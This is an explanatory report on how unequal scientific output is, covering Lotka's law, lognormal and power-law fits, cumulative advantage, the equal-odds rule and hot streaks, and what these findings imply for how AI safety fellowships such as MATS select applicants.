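# Heavy-tailed researcher productivity and how AI safety talent programs should select

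## The question and how AI safety fellowships choose people

A small minority of scientists writes a large share of the most-cited papers, while the typical researcher publishes little and attracts little notice. Statisticians call this kind of distribution heavy-tailed. It matters to anyone who must choose researchers before they have much of a record. Universities and grant agencies have long faced that choice, and in the past few years so have programs that train people for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

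Many people who run AI safety fellowships believe that a handful of participants will account for most of the good their program does. If they are right, a program might do best to admit the applicants with the greatest chance of an exceptional outcome, and accept that many of them will achieve little. A more cautious program would admit the applicants most likely to do solid work. The two policies can select different people, and a program with room for one applicant in twenty has to favor one policy over the other.

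### What a fellowship offers and whom it admits

An AI safety research fellowship gives someone new to the field a mentor, a stipend and a few months to carry out a research project. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a nonprofit program, offers a $19,200 stipend, a $24,000 computing budget and free housing for its summer 2027 cohort, which runs from June to August. Its mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and from independent research groups. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. Pivotal Research runs a nine-week program in London, where about 25 fellows each meet an outside mentor every week and usually finish with a paper or a policy brief. At LASR Labs, also in London, participants work in teams of three or four, and each team writes one academic paper under a supervisor. AI companies also run fellowships. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic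 Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, described a four-month program in which Anthropic staff mentor the fellows, and reported that 25 to 50 percent of earlier fellows received a job offer from the company.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives an unusually full account of admissions for summer 2026, when the program had about 100 mentors and places for about 120 fellows.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants | Share of the previous stage |
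|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a work test, an interview or a ranking from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

A language model did much of the early screening. It rejected applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum and graded the others against written rubrics, and about 60 percent of those graded were cut based on their scores. Mentors made the final choice. Offer rates also differed by track. In empirical research, 107 of 1,683 applicants received offers (6.4 percent), compared with 17 of 445 in policy and strategy (3.8 percent), though one person could apply to several tracks. For its latest round, MATS asks every applicant for two long written answers and a 20-minute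 reasoning test, and those who get far enough in the empirical track also take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Mentors and applicants then rank each other, and a matching process determines the offers.

Pivotal Research says it typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants and that similar programs accept between 1 and 5 percent. With 25 places, a 3 percent rate implies about 800 applicants. Its shortlisted candidates do a short video interview, a work task for a particular mentor and a personal interview. At ERA in Cambridge, the first stage consists mainly of short essays, and only about the top 20 percent of candidates go on to an interview, according to its *About the Fellowship*. A fellowship for doctoral students can be about as hard to enter. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places, or 5.8 percent.

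*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026) reports, using data not yet published at the time, that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Żurek nevertheless expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete such programs in 2026. She also noted that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of places cannot fully explain the low rates. Some programs leave places empty rather than accept applicants who fall below their standard. The rates exaggerate the difficulty of entering the field, since a person can apply to several fellowships and needs only one acceptance.

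### How to measure inequality and prediction

The share of the total that comes from the top 1 percent is a convenient measure of how heavy a distribution's tail is. Suppose that, ten years on, 100 researchers have produced 1,000 units of useful results, with 99 of them producing 7 units each and one producing 307. The top 1 percent then accounts for about 31 percent of the total, which is a very heavy tail. By contrast, the tallest of 100 adults accounts for barely more than 1 percent of their combined height.

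Researchers often describe unequal outcomes with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that curve, sigma (σ), measures the spread, and each standard deviation up the curve multiplies the outcome by the same factor. If the median researcher produces 10 units and sigma is 1, a researcher one standard deviation above the median produces about 27 units, one two standard deviations above produces about 74, and one a standard deviation below produces about 3.7. The top 1 percent's share of total output depends only on sigma. It equals Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 2.33 is the point that only 1 percent of cases exceed.

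| Sigma | Person at the 99th percentile, compared with the median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times | 3% |
| 1 | 10 times | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33 times | 20% |
| 2 | 105 times | 37% |

These figures measure realized inequality, which is how unequal the results turn out to be. A program has to choose people before the results are in, so it can use only predicted inequality, which is how unequal the best forecasts are. In the example of the 100 researchers, a good forecaster might be able to narrow the future star down to a group of ten from their applications, but not tell the ten apart. Each of the ten has a one-in-ten chance of the extra 300 units, so the right forecast is 37 units for each of them and 7 for everyone else. The top 1 percent of people then hold 31 percent of the realized total but less than 4 percent of the predicted total. With no information, the forecast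 for everyone would be 10 units, and there would be no predicted inequality, however unequal the results turned out to be.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square, R-squared, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line forecast from the other explains. A selection score's validity is its correlation with applicants' later outcomes. A validity of 0.3 gives an R-squared of 0.09, or 9 percent. If both scores and outcomes follow bell curves, about 60 of every 100 applicants with above-average scores will have above-average outcomes, compared with 50 of every 100 applicants chosen at random.

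A correlation of 0.3, or an R-squared of 9 percent, is weak for predicting ordinary outcomes. The forecaster in the example has the same correlation, yet a program that admitted the ten people in the promising group would collect 370 units, against an expected 100 from ten people drawn at random. The example favors the forecaster because the star never comes from outside the group, but it shows why the value of a selection score depends on the distribution of outcomes as well as on the correlation.

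### The case for betting on exceptional fellows

Practitioners have mostly made this case in passing. In a public discussion of MATS's 60-person summer 2023 cohort, one commenter suspected that the top one to five scholars produced most of the impact. A MATS team member replied that this was plausible and that the team wanted to look into it. In 2026 a contributor to ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, wrote that a cohort runs mostly for its three best participants, who often have more impact than the other twelve combined. The contributor called the estimate rough and circumstantial. ML4Good admits fifteen or more partly because it cannot tell exactly who the three will be, and partly because a larger group costs less per head. In the same exchange, a staff member of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a community concerned with doing the most good, suggested that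 one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of the impact.

The three guesses imply quite different distributions of impact. If impact is lognormal, the top fifth of a large population holds half of the total when sigma is about 0.84, and the top 1 percent then holds about 7 percent. For five people in every sixty to hold half, sigma has to be about 1.4, and the top 1 percent holds 17 percent. For one in sixty to hold half, sigma has to exceed 2, and the top 1 percent holds 42 percent. Nobody in these discussions offered data that would distinguish between the three guesses.

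People who believe in heavy tails can also disagree about how to select. MATS cited that belief in 2023 as a reason for its demanding application process, and added that, because mentors' time was so scarce, it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Someone looking for outliers could start from the same belief and prefer to admit the weak applicant, because a program loses far more by missing an outlier than by wasting a place.

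Suppose a program must choose between two applicants. Applicant A will almost certainly produce 20 units of useful research. Applicant B has a 95 percent chance of producing 2 units and a 5 percent chance of producing 500, for an expected value of 26.9. A program that wants the largest expected total should take B, although 19 times out of 20 it would have done better with A. Even a cohort of fifteen people like B has a 46 percent chance of containing no exceptional success. A program needs five premises to justify choosing B over A as a general policy.

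1. Impact is very unequal. If the top 1 percent of researchers hold only 3 percent of the total, there are hardly any applicants like B. The best fellows are then a few times better than the typical one, and a program loses little by admitting reliable people and helping all of them.

2. The inequality reflects lasting differences between people. Luck could produce the same skewed totals among researchers of equal ability, just as a lottery produces a few rich winners. In that case there is no special group to find. A program would do better to pay for more attempts, by supporting more people or by supporting each of them for longer, and could choose among applicants on competence and output.

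3. Those differences show at application. Outstanding people may exist and still look like everyone else on a form, in a coding test and in a half-hour interview. Żurek wrote that even the best methods of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with job performance. If the signal is close to nothing, elaborate screening wastes the time of applicants and mentors. A program could then admit at random from everyone above a basic standard, or start with many people and concentrate its money later on those whose work stands out.

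4. The program raises the results of its best fellows. What counts here is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what a fellow achieved and what the same person would have achieved without the program. An evaluator who audited 17 talent programs in 2026 argued that the most impressive applicants are also the likeliest to have found their way into the field unaided. If so, a program can fill its list of alumni with stars and add little to the world by admitting them. Its places would do more for people whose careers it actually changes, who may sit nearer the admissions cutoff.

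5. Impact should be added up without a ceiling. Applicant B comes out ahead only because all 500 units count. Put a cap of 100 units on what any one person may contribute to the total, and B's expected value falls to 6.9 while A's stays at 20. A funder might want a cap because it distrusts very large estimates of a single person's impact, or because the field mainly needs many competent staff. The cautious policy then wins even if everything else in the case for exceptional fellows is true.

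## How unequal scientific output is and what makes it so

The case for betting on exceptional fellows begins with the premise that impact is very unequal. Impact is hard to measure, so most of the evidence is counts of papers, citations and grants. All of these counts are skewed, some far more than others, and how skewed they are depends heavily on which scientists a study includes.

### Papers per scientist

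The best-known early count of papers per scientist is Alfred Lotka's *The frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (1926), which covered chemists from the index of *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907 to 1916 and physicists from a set of historical tables. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that in both groups the number of people with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one paper, and that about 60 percent of all contributors had only one. Lotka plotted the number of people against the number of papers on logarithmic scales, and the points for each group lay close to a straight line, with a slope of 2.02 for the physicists and 1.89 for the chemists. A straight line on such a plot indicates a power law, in which each doubling of the number of papers divides the number of people by the same factor, here about four.

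The encyclopedia article *Lotka's law* has an example that starts with 100 authors of a single paper and stops at ten papers. Grouping its last five rows gives this:

| Papers per author | Authors | Papers they write in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 33 |
| 4 | 6 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 to 10 | 9 | 65 |
| All | 155 | 293 |

The 13 authors with five or more papers are 8 percent of the group and write 29 percent of the papers. The top 1 percent write about 5 percent, but that figure depends on where the table stops. The row for authors with n papers adds 100/n papers, so the total grows without limit as rows are added. Extending the table from ten papers per author to 100 raises the top 1 percent's share to about 19 percent.

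We can't tell from Lotka's data which figure is right. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, found that he had drastically cut off the right-hand end of his data, which covers the most prolific scientists. He fitted the slope to only the first 17 points for physicists and the first 30 for chemists. His law therefore gives a good description of the many scientists who write a few papers, but it is a poor guide to the most prolific, who matter most to a program looking for outliers.

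Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed a bolder rule in 1963. If a field has N authors, the √N most productive write half its papers. Ten people would write half the papers in a field of 100 authors, and 100 people would write half in a field of 10,000. The rule fits poorly even with Lotka's law. For the 155 authors in the table, it predicts that the top 12 write about half the papers, but they write 28 percent.

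William Shockley studied the staff of large laboratories in 1957. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case from this work, in which more than a third of the staff published nothing over four years and a very small fraction wrote a major part of the papers. Shockley concluded that productivity was lognormal. A lognormal quantity can never be zero, so the distribution has to describe each person's underlying rate of publishing. Someone who averages one paper every ten years will usually publish none in a four-year window.

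### From papers to citations

The formula given earlier for the top 1 percent's share of a lognormal total, Φ(σ − 2.33), comes from weighting the bell curve of researchers by their output. A researcher whose log output is z standard deviations above the mean has output proportional to e^(σz), and the number of researchers at z is proportional to e^(−z²/2). Multiplying the two gives the total output at z, which is proportional to e^(−(z−σ)²/2), the same bell curve moved σ to the right. The top 1 percent of researchers lie above z = 2.33, so their share of the total is the fraction of the moved curve above that point, Φ(σ − 2.33).

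*How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review by Daniel and Todd, has the widest collection of such shares. They wrote it mainly for junior researchers in the effective altruism community who want to study the question further. Some of their figures are direct observations, while others come from a lognormal or power-law curve fitted to the data.

| Quantity | Population | Share of the top 1% |
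|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity, by company | Startups funded by Y Combinator | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | Authors with at least 6 weeks | 46% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature* | Scientists with roughly above-average citations there | 26% |
| Income | World, 2005 | 21% |
| Papers in *Nature* | Scientists with the equivalent of at least one solo paper there | 14% |
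| Citations over a career | Physicists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers over a career | Physicists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Output in jobs of medium complexity, such as cook | Job applicants | 3.7% |
| Output in jobs of low complexity, such as mail carrier | Job applicants | 3.0% |

Paper counts, the classic example of scientific inequality, are barely more concentrated at the top than the output of cooks. Citations are more concentrated than papers, both in *Nature* and over whole careers. A person's citation total is the number of papers they write multiplied by the average number of times others cite each one. Both factors are unequal across people, and in these data they are only weakly related. By the top-share formula, sigma is about 0.58 for the physicists' papers and 0.87 for their citations. A physicist at the 99th percentile for papers has 3.8 times as many as the median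 physicist, and one at the 99th percentile for citations has 7.5 times as many as the median.

Those two rows come from a model that Sinatra and colleagues published in 2016, in which a stable personal factor, Q, multiplies the impact of each paper. They fitted it to 2,887 physicists who had written at least ten papers over at least 20 years, with no gap longer than five years. The sample excludes anyone who left research early, so the figures probably understate the inequality among people who are just starting. The figures also provide another test of Price's rule, though a harsh one, since Price had whole fields in mind. Under the rule, 54 people would have written half of this group's papers, but on the fitted curve their share is less than 7 percent.

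The ML4Good contributor's guess that three participants in fifteen outweigh the other twelve implies that the top 1 percent of an AI safety cohort account for about 7 percent of its impact, almost exactly the share measured for career citations. The guess that one person in sixty contributes half implies that the top 1 percent account for 42 percent, six times the measured share. That guess could still be right, because a cohort includes people who leave the field and contribute almost nothing to it. But it would mean that impact is far more concentrated in a cohort than citations are among established scientists.

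One reader who commented on the review, and who worked in finance, objected that the term "heavy-tailed" is misleading because a lognormal distribution with a small sigma is practically a bell curve. If two traits are each distributed like IQ scores and multiplied together, the top 1 percent of results make up only 1.6 percent of the total. Anyone who argues for a heavy tail because research success depends on several factors multiplied together must therefore also show that those factors vary a lot. Daniel and Todd largely agreed, and they advise asking how heavy a tail is instead of whether it is heavy.

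The other objection was that citations can exaggerate differences in quality, because scientists tend to cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good. One commenter doubted that a funder should pay the best researcher much more just for getting 1,000 more citations, since somebody else might have done almost equally useful work if that researcher had never been funded. Daniel replied that what ultimately matters is the effect on the world, whether it comes from talent, resources or luck. That is a good reason to judge researchers by their results, but it does not make citations a good measure of those results. If the second-best paper would have served nearly as well, the citation gap exaggerates how much would be lost by not selecting the top paper's author.

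Daniel and Todd also distinguished inequality in actual performance from inequality in predicted performance, and were more cautious about the second. They still thought predicted performance was often heavy-tailed in complex work, but after the review they were slightly less confident that extreme cases were widespread.

### Talent, cumulative advantage and luck

According to *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a blog post by an ecologist, Shockley noticed that the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50 to 100 percent more than the average one and produce ten times as much. He concluded that a manager who wants the most output per dollar should hire the most productive researchers. The argument seems even stronger for a fellowship, which pays every fellow the same stipend. But it works only if those researchers would stay highly productive in the new job,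 and that depends on why they produced more.

One explanation Shockley offered is that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. He listed eight abilities, including thinking of a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write, and persisting with the changes a journal requires. If a person's publication rate is proportional to the product of all eight, someone 50 percent better than average at each will publish about 26 times as much as the average person (1.5⁸). Someone very bad at any one of them will publish almost nothing, although a commenter on the blog post noted that a collaborator can make up for a missing skill.

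A simplified version shows how the curve arises. Suppose that each of the eight abilities is equally likely to be 25 percent above a common standard or 20 percent below it, and that being good at one doesn't make a person more likely to be good at another. One researcher in 256 is good at all eight and produces about six times the standard output, while one in 256 is bad at all eight and produces about a sixth of it. The rest fall in between, and the distribution is close to lognormal. The top 1 percent produce about 4 percent of the total, the same share as for the physicists' papers.

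Researchers' total output can also diverge when the researchers themselves do not differ, if success brings further success. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect in 1968. Well-known scientists get more credit for similar work, and the credit brings them money, students and time, which help them produce more. Price turned the idea into a probability model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* in 1976. His model yields a family of skewed curves, with an inverse-square law like Lotka's as a limiting case.

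Cumulative advantage can produce large gaps even between two equally able researchers. In a simple model, each starts with one paper, and their chance of writing the next one equals their share of the papers so far. Whoever writes the third paper then has a two-in-three chance of writing the fourth. Once they have 100 papers between them, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so about half the time one researcher has at least three times as many papers as the other. If a fair coin decided who wrote each new paper, the chance of a gap that wide would be less than one in a million.

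Luck alone can also produce the curve, but only if it compounds. The median physicist in the data of Sinatra and colleagues wrote about 28 papers. If all the physicists had the same prospects and their papers arrived independently, the physicist at the 99th percentile would have written about 41. On the fitted curve, that physicist wrote more than 100. Now suppose that all researchers start with the same output and that each year, with even odds, a researcher's output either rises by 25 percent, because a grant comes through or a good student joins, or falls by 20 percent. After eight years, one researcher in 256 has had eight good years and produces about six times the starting output, and one in 256 has had eight bad years and produces about a sixth of it.

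This is the same distribution that the eight abilities gave, so no one could tell from the curve alone whether talent or luck had produced it. A selection committee needs to know which it was, because if every career started again, the researcher with eight strong abilities would very likely come out ahead again, while the lucky researcher would have the same one in 256 chance of doing so as everyone else.

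In 1974, Paul Allison and John Stewart compared scientists at different career stages and found that output was more unequal among those with longer careers. Fixed abilities alone would not produce this pattern. Cumulative advantage would, and so would compounding luck, since each extra year of chance events spreads researchers further apart. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at individual careers, as the work on Q and on the equal-odds rule (the finding that a person's hits rise in proportion to total output) does.

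### The dispute over power laws

Psychologists who study work had long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) challenged this assumption in *The Best and the Rest*, using 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In their largest study, they counted the articles that 490,185 researchers published in the five leading journals of each of 54 academic fields between January 2000 and June 2009. They compared a bell curve and a power law for every sample, and the power law fitted better in all 54 fields. The average misfit was about 24,000 for the power law and 44 trillion for the bell curve.

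The margin over the bell curve shows that the counts are not bell-shaped, but very little about which skewed shape they have, because almost any skewed curve would have fit better. Authors entered the data only if they had at least one article, and they averaged about two. A bell curve centered near two and wide enough to include the most prolific authors would put many people below zero.

In *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied that the extreme skew might come from the measures O'Boyle and Aguinis had chosen. They set out seven conditions for a fair test, including that the measure should reflect a person's behavior, combine many instances of it and cover the full range of performers. The need to cover the full range is a problem for data from leading journals. Marritt explained in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the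 one you think* that sampling only the upper end of a bell curve gives many people near the cutoff and a few far above it, which looks like a power law. Daniel and Todd calculated that the top 1 percent hold 3.6 percent of the total in the right half of a standard bell curve, compared with 4.0 percent for the physicists' papers.

How unequal performance looks can depend on how it is measured. Beck and colleagues found no heavy tail in the points professional basketball players score per minute on court, but career points are strongly skewed because coaches give slightly better players many more minutes. A mathbabe blog post, *if you redefine performance magical things happen* (2015), made the same argument about papers, songs and sales, saying that O'Boyle and Aguinis had equated performance with output and that the Matthew effect could explain the skew in output. O'Boyle and Aguinis, who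 deliberately chose measures that affect pay and promotion, could answer that employers reward output. A fellowship has reason to care about both performance and output, because it wants large results but at admission can select only for what applicants bring.

Aguinis later backed away from the power law. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared seven distributions, two at a time, on 229 samples that included the same 54 academic fields. A pure power law was the likely best fit for only 5 samples, and a lognormal for 13. For 171 samples, or 75 percent, the likely best fit was a curve whose far tail falls off exponentially, either a plain exponential or a power law with a cutoff. The difference matters most at the extreme. In one of the paper's illustrations, the output of 1,000 people follows a pure power law with a very heavy tail. The top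 10 percent produce 99.5 percent of the output, and the best person produces more than seven times as much as the second best. A cutoff makes people that productive much rarer.

For scientists, the new result is weaker than the 75 percent suggests. Joo and colleagues first compared how well the curves fit, which settled only 13 of the 54 academic fields, nine of them in favor of the lognormal. They then broke ties in favor of the simpler curve. One of their rules counted the lognormal as too flexible, so it lost ties to more rigid curves such as the power law with a cutoff. The power law with a cutoff ended up with 34 fields, only three of which had been settled by fit. Joo and colleagues defended the rule with simulated data, where their full procedure picked the right distribution 91 percent of the time, against 58 percent without the rule. Still, in most fields, fit alone did not separate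 the curves. 80,000 Hours (2021), a careers advice organization that Todd co-founded, drew a similar lesson from his review with Daniel. It concluded that the lognormal usually seems to fit somewhat better than the power law, but that it is often impossible to tell, and that estimating the share held by the top performers is more useful.

Joo and colleagues also tried to infer causes from the shapes of the distributions. They attributed the lognormal to feedback between past and future output, exponential tails to steady differences in how fast people produce, and the pure power law to rare, enormous jumps. But the same shapes can have other causes. Shockley's model of eight abilities produces a lognormal without feedback, and Price's model produces a power law from ordinary feedback, without enormous jumps.

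### Competition for grants

*On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) tried the same kind of inference on research funding. It counted awards made between 1996 and 2016 to faculty at American universities, covering 524 biologists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,323 computer scientists with grants from the National Science Foundation. The median biologist had 16 awards, and the most any biologist had was 213. Among the computer scientists, the median was 8 and the most was 79. The study also covered German fighter pilots of the Second World War and Olympic swimmers and fencers.

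They fitted three curves to the upper part of each distribution, which for the grants meant roughly the top 80 percent of people. A power law represented runaway advantage, in which a few early winners take most of what follows. A geometric curve represented near-chance, in which one award does not change the odds of the next. A lognormal represented what they called relative fairness, in which skill has repeated chances to accumulate. The lognormal fitted best for both groups of scientists, and the test rejected the power law for both. The geometric curve also narrowly passed for the computer scientists.

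The exception was the 228 biologists who won their first grant between 1996 and 2000, around the time Congress doubled the NIH budget. The geometric curve fitted them best. Zhukov and colleagues inferred that easier funding had weakened the link between one success and the next, so that fewer people pulled far ahead. If they are right, the funding system partly determines how unequal scientists' records become. But the evidence for a change is thin, because the lognormal also fitted this group adequately, and the geometric curve adequately fitted both later groups of biologists.

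The sample also includes only people with at least two awards, which left out about three quarters of the biologists on the original faculty lists and more than a third of the computer scientists. Zhukov and colleagues did not know how many proposals each person had submitted, so someone with 40 awards may have been unusually good or may have applied far more often. They also gave every named investigator full credit for a shared grant, which favors people who join large teams. The lognormal result is evidence against a contest in which a few winners take nearly everything, but it is much weaker evidence that skill made the difference, because compounding luck among equally skilled applicants would also produce a lognormal tail.

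## The equal-odds rule and what it implies for choosing people

To separate lasting ability from luck, researchers follow scientists from one paper to the next. Much of that work starts from the equal-odds rule, which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed in the 1980s. Call a paper a hit if its impact passes a stated threshold, such as the top 1 percent by citations in its field and year. Under the rule, a scientist who writes twice as many papers as a colleague can expect twice as many hits:

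H = ρT + u

Here T is the number of papers a person has written, H is the number of those papers that are hits, and ρ (rho) is the average hit ratio, or hits divided by papers. The person's actual hits minus the expected number, ρT, is u, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with T. If ρ is 5 percent, someone with 40 papers can expect two hits, and if they have five, their u is 3.

The rule rests on the idea that scientists can't tell in advance which of their ideas will work. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, quotes the philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1855 that the only hope was to "multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments". People who try more ideas should therefore have more successes and more failures.

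Discussions of the rule often run together three different claims:

- The hit ratio does not depend on volume. On average, prolific scientists turn the same share of their papers into hits as scientists who write little.
- The hit ratio does not drift within a career. A scientist's fortieth paper is as likely to be a hit as the first.
- The hit ratio is the same for everyone. This claim is called strict equal odds.

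Simonton's equation allows some scientists to do better work than others, with the differences captured by the term u. Only the strict version of equal odds rules this out. A field can contain perfectionists, who publish rarely but nearly always well, and mass producers, whose many papers attract few citations. The rule requires only that prolific scientists as a group do neither better nor worse per paper than the rest.

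### Whether prolific scientists write better papers

Prolific scientists seem to have about the same hit ratio as others, or a slightly higher one. In records of about 1.5 million inventors, 1,742 psychologists and 20,296 scientists from many fields, the correlation between the number of works a person produced and their average citations per work was at most 0.07.

The link may be somewhat stronger than that. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) estimated how paper counts vary with Q, the personal factor that multiplies each paper's impact, among the 2,887 physicists described earlier. Its estimates imply a correlation of 0.34 on a logarithmic scale. A physicist with twice as many papers as another would then typically get about 20 percent more citations per paper, enough to raise a hit ratio of 5 percent to about 7 percent. The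 two results may differ partly because logarithms keep one famous paper from dominating a person's average.

Computer science, the field closest to much AI safety research, may be an exception. A London School of Economics blog post on Swedish data from 2008 to 2011 reported that scientists who published less did not generally have a higher citation impact, but that computer science and the humanities departed from the pattern in other fields. The post suggested that prolific authors in those two areas write more for readers outside academia, in which case citation counts would not capture much of what those readers gained.

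Simonton now defends the rule less firmly than some of the people who test it. He wrote in 2022 that his theory requires quality to rise with quantity, but that the ratio between them need not stay constant, since returns might diminish. He believed later research had proved his original assumption wrong, though he still considers the rule worth studying.

### Whether everyone has the same odds

Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020), in *Strict Equal Odds*, developed a test of whether everyone has the same hit ratio. Suppose everyone in a field writes 40 papers and 5 percent of the papers are hits. If every paper is equally likely to be a hit, luck alone will give some people more hits than others, and the variance in hits per person will be 40 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 1.9. If instead half the researchers have a hit ratio of 2 percent and the other half 8 percent, the average is still 5 percent,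 but the variance rises to 3.3.

Forthmann and colleagues compared the variance expected under strict equal odds with the variance in published data on creativity tests, brainstorming and scientific output. Variance above the expected level means that people's hit ratios differ. Variance below it is evidence against even the looser rule, because people are then more alike than chance would make them. They concluded that the looser rule was still a very useful starting point.

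Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, compared several models on the records of 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. A model in which citations rose in proportion to papers did better than one that could fit any straight line, as the looser rule predicts. But a model that gave every neurosurgeon the same rate of citations per paper did far worse than one that gave each a separate rate. Six had rates well above the others. An earlier ranking had put Elsberg among the ten most creative neurosurgeons, but he came near the bottom of the 50 once the model accounted for how much he had written.

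One paper can collect many citations, so a single lucky paper can make its author look consistently better than everyone else. Forthmann and Dumas therefore also counted each neurosurgeon's papers with at least one citation, a measure in which each paper counts at most once. The model with personal rates again did better, but the neurosurgeons were harder to tell apart.

In a larger test, Sinatra and colleagues simulated careers in which all physicists drew their papers from the same distribution of impact and differed only in how many papers they wrote. The simulation did not match real careers, in which physicists whose other papers did well also had more successful best papers. That should not happen if only volume and luck separate people. Of the five measures they used to rank physicists, the number of papers was the worst at identifying Nobel laureates.

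The evidence therefore goes against strict equal odds, but it does not show that differences in personal rates are innate, or even that they come from the researchers themselves. Forthmann and Dumas list institutions and luck, along with ability, among the likely sources of a high personal rate.

### When the best work comes

Sinatra and colleagues also studied when in a career the best paper appears. They measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years and found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last. They called this the random-impact rule, and it also held in six other disciplines.

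Most physicists publish their most-cited paper within 20 years of their first, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the equal-odds rule, because changes in how much they publish could account for it. Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers while keeping the publication dates, and the timing of the most-cited papers showed the same peak and decline. Papers just before and just after the most-cited one were also no better than usual.

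The timing of a scientist's Nobel-winning work can vary widely. Frank Wilczek won the physics prize for the first paper he published. John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists and found a pattern that the random-impact rule does not predict. Each of a person's three best works could fall anywhere in the sequence of their works, but the three tended to fall close together. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as they would be by chance. For someone with 50 papers, that raises the probability from 4 percent to about 6 percent.

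A simple model reproduced the clustering. It gives each person a usual level of performance and one hot streak, a period when that level is higher. When Liu and colleagues fitted the model to real careers and allowed up to three streaks, 90 percent of scientists had at least one, and 68 percent of those had only one. A streak typically lasted about 3.7 years, and scientists wrote no more papers than usual during it. Because streaks start at random, the best paper can appear anywhere in a career, even though a scientist's odds of writing it change over time.

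A hot streak can come from one discovery that leads to several papers, which readers then cite together, rather than from a temporary improvement in the scientist's ability. An admissions committee that counts each of those papers as separate evidence of ability will overrate the applicant.

Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, compared people's work before and during a hot streak. Scientists tended to try varied topics beforehand and then concentrate on a few. A streak was 19.2 percent more likely than the baseline to begin when exploration was followed by focus, and less likely than the baseline when either occurred without the other. This is a correlation, and scientists may narrow their work because they have already found something promising. A fellowship therefore cannot count on starting a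 streak by giving someone a single project for three months. But an applicant with papers on several unrelated topics may be less aimless than they appear.

### Volume, hit ratio and a fellowship's choice

Suppose that 5 percent of a researcher's papers are hits and that each paper succeeds or fails independently. The chance of at least one hit is 40 percent with 10 papers (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 87 percent with 40. If everyone had the same hit ratio, a program that wanted hits could choose the people likely to write the most papers, but a modest difference in hit ratio can change who is likely to produce the most hits.

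| Researcher | Papers | Hit ratio | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| B | 40 | 5% | 2.0 | 87% |
| C | 30 | 8% | 2.4 | 92% |
| D | 15 | 8% | 1.2 | 71% |
| E | 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 55% |

C writes a quarter fewer papers than B but has better prospects. D writes fewer than half as many papers as E but can expect 50 percent more hits.

A program would like to know a researcher's hit ratio, but it can easily see only the number of papers. If one researcher has a true ratio of 8 percent and another 5 percent, and each writes 40 papers, the better one will have more hits only 62 percent of the time. They will tie 16 percent of the time, and the weaker one will have more hits 22 percent of the time. Applicants to a fellowship have usually written far fewer than 40 papers, so their hit counts are even weaker evidence of their true ratios.

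Sustained output is therefore useful evidence. Every finished paper helps show how fast a person works, whereas hits are too rare to give a good estimate of someone's ratio of hits to papers. Candidates have to be compared by rate rather than total output, since a 30-year-old has had more time to publish than a 22-year-old. Relying on past output also assumes that productive people will stay productive and remain in research.

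A single early success is strong evidence that an applicant will produce more hits if a few people have hit ratios many times higher than the rest, but weak evidence if ratios are fairly similar. Suppose half of all applicants have a ratio of 5 percent and half 8 percent, for an average of 6.5 percent. If an applicant's only paper is a hit, the chance that they belong to the better group rises from 50 to 62 percent, but the forecast for their next paper rises only from 6.5 to 6.8 percent. Now suppose the two groups have ratios of 1 and 12 percent. The average is the same, but the hit raises the forecast to 11 percent. An early success may also mean that the applicant is in a hot streak with a year or two left to run.

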